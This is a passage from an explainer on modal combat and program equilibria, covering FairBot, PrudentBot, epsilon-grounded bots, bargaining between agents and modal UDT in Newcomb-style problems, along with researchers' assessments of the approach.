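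Multicore's program simulated what the opponent would do now, and what it would do on the next two turns if it were met with defection. If the predicted moves were "cooperate, defect, defect", the program played tit-for-tat. Otherwise it defected. Much like PrudentBot, it cooperated only with opponents that would both cooperate and punish defection, but it used simulation to identify them. To avoid an endless loop, it simulated the opponent playing against tit-for-tat instead of against Multicore's own program.

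The betting also led some people to submit programs whose only purpose was to cooperate with a favoured competitor. Multicore benefited from four of these helpers without having arranged it, but calculated that the top five would have finished in the same order without any helpers. Filan, who came third, said on AXRP that the best plan would have been to bet on your own program and submit helpers for it. Filan also thought that simple checks on the text of an opponent's code were better than nothing for programs this short.

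### Proofs of limited length

None of these tournaments tested FairBot or PrudentBot, so the case for running them as real programs depends on what people have proved about limited searches for proofs. In 2014, Barasz and colleagues wrote that bounded versions of all their tools existed and that, "with the right parameters", all their theorems would hold for real algorithms. They withdrew that claim in 2021, updating the paper to indicate that bounded versions of its results had not yet been proved.

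For FairBot, the gap is much smaller. Andrew Critch proved a bounded version of Löb's theorem in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). The theorem covers finite FairBots with large enough search limits, even if the two bots' limits differ, but it doesn't make their search fast enough for a ten-second tournament.

Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, says that the choice of which proofs to search matters more for PrudentBot than for FairBot, and leaves some problems open. PrudentBot has to prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. If the opponent is a FairBot, PrudentBot has to prove that the FairBot's own search will fail, so the result may depend on how far each of them searches. PrudentBot's 8 points in the round robin therefore apply to idealised agents with unlimited searches.

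### Simulation with a way out

Programs can also cooperate robustly without any proof search. Two programs that simulate each other normally never finish, but in 2019 Oesterheld proposed a simple fix called the ε-grounded FairBot. With a small probability ε, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

When two of these programs meet, each simulation starts another until one program happens to cooperate immediately. Each program further up the chain then copies that move, so both players cooperate. If ε is 10%, the chain is ten programs long on average. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* implements the bot in a few lines of Python, but notes that it can take a long time to run.

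The drawback is that the bot can be exploited, because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε and then receives the sucker's payoff. It also always cooperates with CooperateBot, as FairBot does. With the payoffs used here, DefectBot averages 1 + 2ε points against it, which is less than the 2 points for mutual cooperation as long as ε is below one half.

Oesterheld shows that the ε-grounded bot also cooperates with the ordinary, proof-based FairBot. The ε-grounded bot either cooperates immediately or copies FairBot, so PA can prove that it cooperates if FairBot does. FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the ε-grounded bot does. By Löb's theorem, there is then a proof that the ε-grounded bot cooperates, and FairBot finds this proof and cooperates.

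PrudentBot would defect against the ε-grounded bot, because that bot occasionally cooperates with DefectBot and so fails PrudentBot's second test. Oesterheld relaxes the test so that an opponent passes if PA+1 proves that it defects against DefectBot with at least a chosen probability. If that threshold is no higher than 1 − ε, the two bots cooperate. With a threshold of 95%, for example, PrudentBot cooperates with a bot whose ε is 5% and defects against one whose ε is 10%.

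## Other games and other decision problems

Modal agents can play other games with only small changes to the definition. Each agent must know which player it is and have one formula for each available move, and exactly one of those formulas must hold. The chain of worlds still gives the result of every match. In the prisoner's dilemma that Barasz and colleagues studied, there is a good equilibrium in which one player submits FairBot and the other PrudentBot. Neither gains by switching alone, and the two can't both gain by switching together. Some other games have no such equilibrium, or no equilibrium at all.

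### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. In the ordinary game, if both players toss a coin, neither can do better by changing strategy. In the modal version, players can choose at random which agent to submit, but the agent itself can't toss a coin. A player who knows the probabilities of the other player's choice of agent can then win almost every time.

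The proof uses an agent called PerseveranceBot. Its move in world 0 is arbitrary, and in each later world it plays the move that would have won against its opponent's move in the previous world. A modal agent's move eventually settles, so PerseveranceBot settles on the winning reply one world later. Suppose the first player's agent plays heads if PA proves that its opponent plays heads, and otherwise plays tails. PerseveranceBot is the second player, so it wins if the choices differ.

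| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player's agent | heads | heads | tails | tails | tails |
| PerseveranceBot | heads | tails | tails | heads | heads |

PerseveranceBot is not a modal agent, because it never stops updating. But a version that stops updating after some world N is a modal agent, and it does just as well against any opponent that has settled by world N. For any finite set of opponents, you can choose N large enough to beat them all.

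This rules out an equilibrium. You can number all the modal agents 1, 2, 3 and so on, so any random choice among them puts a share of its probability as close to 100% as you like on some finite set. A single agent beats everything in that set, so each player can find a reply that wins with probability as close to 1 as they like. In an equilibrium, both players would therefore have to win for certain, which is impossible.

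### A dilemma with a larger temptation

Suppose that a lone defector in the prisoner's dilemma gets 10 points instead of 3, with the other payoffs unchanged. Two PrudentBots are still in equilibrium and earn 2 each, but the players could do better. If each independently cooperates with probability p, each expects 1 + 8p − 7p² points. The maximum is 23/7, or about 3.29, at p = 4/7. If they could arrange for exactly one of them to defect, with each equally likely to be the defector, each would average 5.

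Modal agents make this possible without communication between the players. The first player submits X₁ or X₂ with equal probability, and the second submits Y₁ or Y₂.

- X₁ cooperates if PA+1 proves that its opponent defects.
- X₂ cooperates unless PA+1 proves that its opponent cooperates.
- Y₁ cooperates if PA proves "if PA is inconsistent, my opponent cooperates".
- Y₂ cooperates if PA proves "if PA is inconsistent, my opponent defects".

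PA is inconsistent only in world 0, so Y₁ and Y₂ respond only to what their opponent does there. X₁ cooperates in world 0 and X₂ defects, which works as a signal and doesn't affect the real payoffs. Y₁ cooperates with X₁ and defects against X₂, while Y₂ does the reverse. X₁ and X₂ both end up making the opposite of their opponent's move.

| | Y₁ | Y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | X₁ gets 10, Y₁ gets 0 | X₁ gets 0, Y₂ gets 10 |
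| X₂ | X₂ gets 0, Y₁ gets 10 | X₂ gets 10, Y₂ gets 0 |

The same trick works in any game. One player randomly draws a combination of moves, one for each player, and submits an agent that signals the other players' moves in the early worlds. The other players' agents read the signals and make those moves. Players who choose independently can therefore achieve any pattern of outcomes that a shared lottery could.

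But these four agents are not in equilibrium, because the second player could switch to DefectBot, which exploits both X₁ and X₂ and gets 10 points every time. To prevent this, each player can choose from an infinite series of agents at levels 0, 1, 2, ..., with each level 10% less likely than the one before. A higher-level agent lets an opponent exploit it only if its own player's lower-level agents of the other type would exploit that opponent in return. DefectBot then gets 10 points only against level-0 agents, which appear 10% of the time, and 1 point against all the others, for an average of 1.9. No other agent averages more than 5, so this is an equilibrium in which both players expect 5.

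The infinite series is necessary. Suppose a player used only agents up to some maximum rank and averaged more than 2 points. The highest-ranked of these agents, X, would have to exploit some agent Y. The other player could then replace Y with an agent that runs enough extra tests to recognise X, defects against it, and treats nearly every other agent as Y did. This would improve the other player's score, so the original choices were not an equilibrium.

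### Agents that can randomise

Matching pennies stops being a problem if the agents can toss coins themselves. Each agent then chooses from a finite set of probability distributions over its moves, based on what it can prove about its opponents' probabilities. Every game has an equilibrium in this version, because each player can submit an agent that ignores its opponents and plays its part in an equilibrium of the ordinary game. In matching pennies, this agent tosses a coin to choose its move.

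Agents can often use proofs to improve on an ordinary equilibrium. Given a set of strategies that everyone prefers to the equilibrium, each agent follows its preferred strategy if it can prove that the others will do the same, and by Löb's theorem they all do. If someone deviates, the others go back to the equilibrium, ignoring the worlds before the deviation showed up. In the 10-point dilemma, two agents of this kind could each cooperate with probability 4/7 and earn 3.29.

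Reaching 5 still requires exactly one player to defect every time, which agents that toss coins independently can't guarantee. The players have to go back to deterministic agents, and therefore to agents of unlimited rank. The work on general games left open whether every game has a Pareto optimal equilibrium, meaning one where no other outcome would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. If every game does have one, but some of these equilibria need agents of unlimited rank, it's hard to say whether that counts in favour of modal combat as a model of cooperation.

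Games with three or more players also raise the problem of alliances. Suppose three pirates each propose a way to divide ten gold coins, and they adopt any division that two of them propose. If no two proposals match, they throw the coins overboard. Whatever the pirates' strategies are, some pair could do better by agreeing to split the third pirate's share. This is true even if the pirates can read one another's code or randomize their choices.

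### Bargaining over which deal to accept

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is the obvious outcome for two FairBots to look for. Many other games have several possible deals that are better for both players than the equilibrium, and the agents have to agree on one. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* considers four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma that pays 3 each for cooperation, 2 each for defection, and 5 and 0 if only one player defects. Each player gets 8 in total if both always defect and 12 if both always cooperate. But if your opponent defects in one round and all other moves are cooperative, you get 9 and your opponent gets 14, which you would both still prefer to 8.

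Suppose you think 12 each is fair, and your opponent insists on 9 for you and 14 for themselves. If neither of you gives way, you each get 8. Offering a list of deals doesn't help, since a clever opponent will pick the one that suits them best. Splitting the difference rewards people for exaggerating what they consider fair.

Yudkowsky's solution is to accept any deal that gives your opponent no more than they would get under the deal you think is fair. You accept deals that give your opponent at most 12, and your opponent accepts deals that give you at most 9. The best deal you both accept gives you 9 and your opponent 12, which you can reach by randomizing among the possible outcomes. Your opponent gets no more than your original proposal offered, so they gain nothing by insisting on 14. Yudkowsky also suggests making the limits slightly stricter for more extreme demands, so that a player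 who insists on one does worse.

Turning this into modal agents requires both sides to look for the same deal with the same proof system. If both used plain PA for every deal, one agent could prove that the other had moved on to the last deal only by proving that the other's earlier searches had failed, and PA can't prove that. Benja Fallenstein suggested putting the deals in an order that both agents know, starting with those furthest above the fallback, and using PA+n for the n-th deal.

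| Deal (you, opponent) | You look for it | Your opponent looks for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. (12, 12) | using PA+1 | skips it |
| 2. (9, 14) | skips it | using PA+2 |
| 3. (9, 12) | using PA+3 | using PA+3 |

PA+3 can prove that the searches in PA+1 and PA+2 fail. When both agents reach the third deal, they are in the position of two FairBots, and they agree on it.

The agents still need to share the list of deals and its order, which is more than two FairBots need. If each agent would let the other have more than the other asks for, they accept several good deals in common, and each has a reason to prefer an order that favours itself. One proposed fix is for each agent to accept only deals that give neither side more than the deal it considers fair. But if two people are dividing a dollar and each thinks the other should have all of it, this rule leaves both with nothing. *Cooperative Oracles*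 later generalised Yudkowsky's idea to games in which each player has a set of outcomes where it doesn't feel exploited.

### Modal UDT

The agents so far were all designed for a particular game. Updateless decision theory (UDT) is meant to be a more general way to make decisions in a world that may contain copies or predictions of you. You choose the strategy that would be best for all the copies together, then do what it recommends. Vladimir Slepnev, posting as cousin_it, wrote a version of UDT in provability logic, known as modal UDT, in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*.

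The simplest version has a statement A for "the agent acts" and a statement O for "the good outcome happens". The agent's rule is A ↔ □(A → O), so it acts if and only if PA proves that acting leads to the good outcome. If O is the same as A, the agent acts and the good outcome happens. If O is ¬A, the good outcome happens exactly when the agent doesn't act. A is then equivalent to □⊥, which is false, so the agent doesn't act and the good outcome happens again.

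When there are more actions and outcomes, the agent goes through the outcomes from best to worst and, for each one, checks the actions in a fixed order. It takes the first action for which PA proves "if I take this action, I get this outcome", or a default action if it never finds a proof. The environment is also a formula, but it can depend directly on what the agent does, while the agent can depend only on what it can prove about the environment.

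For example, suppose action *b* yields 5 and action *a* yields 10, and the agent checks *b* first. It starts by looking for a proof that *b* yields 10.

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA proves "if I take *b*, I get 10" | true | false | false | false |
| PA proves "if I take *a*, I get 10" | true | true | true | true |
| Action | *b* | *a* | *a* | *a* |
| Payoff | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

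The agent correctly takes *a*. But since it never takes *b*, the statement "if I take *b*, I get 10" is vacuously true, as is every other statement about what happens if it takes *b*. These are called spurious counterfactuals, and an agent that acted on one could choose badly. This agent can't, because if PA proved the statement about *b*, the agent would take *b* and get 5, and PA would have proved something false.

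Slepnev originally wrote that the agent can't prove spurious counterfactuals. Fallenstein replied that it sometimes can. If the agent checks *a* first, PA proves that it takes *a*, and therefore that "if I take *b*, I get 10". This spurious counterfactual is harmless because the agent already gets the best outcome. Slepnev accepted the correction.

Fallenstein then proved that for every "fair" problem, there are true axioms that, when added to PA, let modal UDT get the best possible outcome. A problem is fair if PA can verify that the payoff depends only on the agent's action and not on how the agent chose it. In *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, Fallenstein showed that modal UDT does at least as well as any rival decision theory if modal UDT's axioms can prove the rival's action and payoff. According to a comment there, PA+n is enough if n is large, so you don't need special axioms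 for each problem.

However, no single n is large enough for every problem. For any modal decision theory, you can build an "evil" problem that computes which action the theory would take and gives a lower payoff to any agent that takes it. This still counts as fair, because all agents that take the same action get the same payoff. A different theory, or modal UDT with a larger n, can do better on it.

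### When the environment predicts the agent

These guarantees fail if the environment responds to what it can prove about the agent, as every opponent in modal combat does. Suppose one problem rewards the agent if PA proves that it takes *a*, and another rewards it if PA proves that it takes *b*. An agent that always takes *a* wins the first, and one that always takes *b* wins the second, but no modal decision theory wins both. Every boxed statement is true in world 0, so the agent takes the same action there in both problems. If that action is *b*, PA can't prove in the first problem that the agent takes *a*, and if it is *a*, PA can't prove in the second that the agent takes *b*.

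In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor puts $1 million in the closed box if PA proves that you will take only that box. Suppose modal UDT faces this problem using PA, and considers the option of taking only the closed box before the option of taking both.

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
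| Agent takes | one box | both | both | one box | default |
| Closed box | $1 million | $1 million | empty | empty | empty |

In world 0 the agent takes one box, so "if I take both, I get $1,001,000" is true because the agent doesn't take both. In world 1 the agent can therefore prove that statement, and takes both. From world 2 on, the predictor can't prove that the agent takes one box, so it leaves the closed box empty. By world 4 all the agent's searches have failed, and it falls back on its default action, which gets it $1,000 or nothing. An agent that always took one box would have got $1 million.

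A natural response is to give the agent a stronger proof system for each successive search. Escalating modal UDT uses PA+n for its n-th search, so later searches can take into account that earlier ones failed. LaVictoire conjectured that a predictor using PA+m could always predict this agent in simple environments if m was larger than the number of searches, but the conjecture turned out to be false.

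Suppose *b* earns 5 points, and *a* earns 10 if PA+100 proves that the agent takes *b* and 0 otherwise. PA+100 can't prove this, although it would seem more than strong enough to predict an agent that makes only six searches. In worlds 0 to 100 the condition for the 10 points holds automatically, and the agent takes *a*. It doesn't switch to *b* until world 102, which is two worlds too late, because PA+100 could prove that the agent takes *b* only if the agent took *b* in every world from 100 onwards. Using PA+102 in the environment moves the switch to world 104. In some environments of this kind, escalating modal UDT does worse than an agent that always takes the same action.

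### How researchers have judged the approach

Fallenstein argued for this kind of work because a fully specified toy model lets you prove exactly what an agent does, or write a program to find out. You then have to state assumptions such as fairness, and other people can show that a result is false without them. For example, Fallenstein and Nate Soares, also at MIRI, extended the program for modal combat to handle modal UDT, and running it on Newcomb's problem showed that the agent takes its default action. They thought they had already proved a different result on a whiteboard, but when they went back to the proof, they found a mistake in it.

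The obvious objection to modal combat is that it assumes unlimited proof searches, and Arbital concedes that the assumptions are "a bit overpowered". A commenter on the work on general games praised it but considered modal combat "increasingly deprecated" compared with studying decision theory using logical inductors. A logical inductor, which MIRI researchers introduced in 2016, is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including ones it hasn't yet proved or disproved, and improves those probabilities over time. An agent that uses one can assign a probability to its opponent's move without a proof. This is closer to how any real agent would have to reason, but it loses the short tables that give the exact outcome of a modal match.

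*Infra-Bayesian haggling* calls the results from modal combat the strongest so far on this sort of cooperation, but objects that they concern agents "crafted for specific games", when cooperation would ideally follow from general rules of reasoning. The objection fits FairBot and PrudentBot well. It fits modal UDT less well, because modal UDT uses the same procedure for every problem. However, modal UDT's guarantees fail once other agents start predicting it, which is when cooperation by proof would matter.

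The alternative in *Infra-Bayesian haggling* is an agent that learns over many rounds. It acts on the hypothesis about the other players that offers it the highest payoff until events contradict it, then moves to the most promising one left. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two such agents begin by expecting to exploit each other and gradually lower their demands. The post argues that two players will typically, though not always, reach a Pareto-optimal outcome, but so far it gives only an informal sketch of the argument for a simplified model. Even a complete proof wouldn't cover the single-round game that FairBot and PrudentBot play, because these agents need many rounds to learn about each other.
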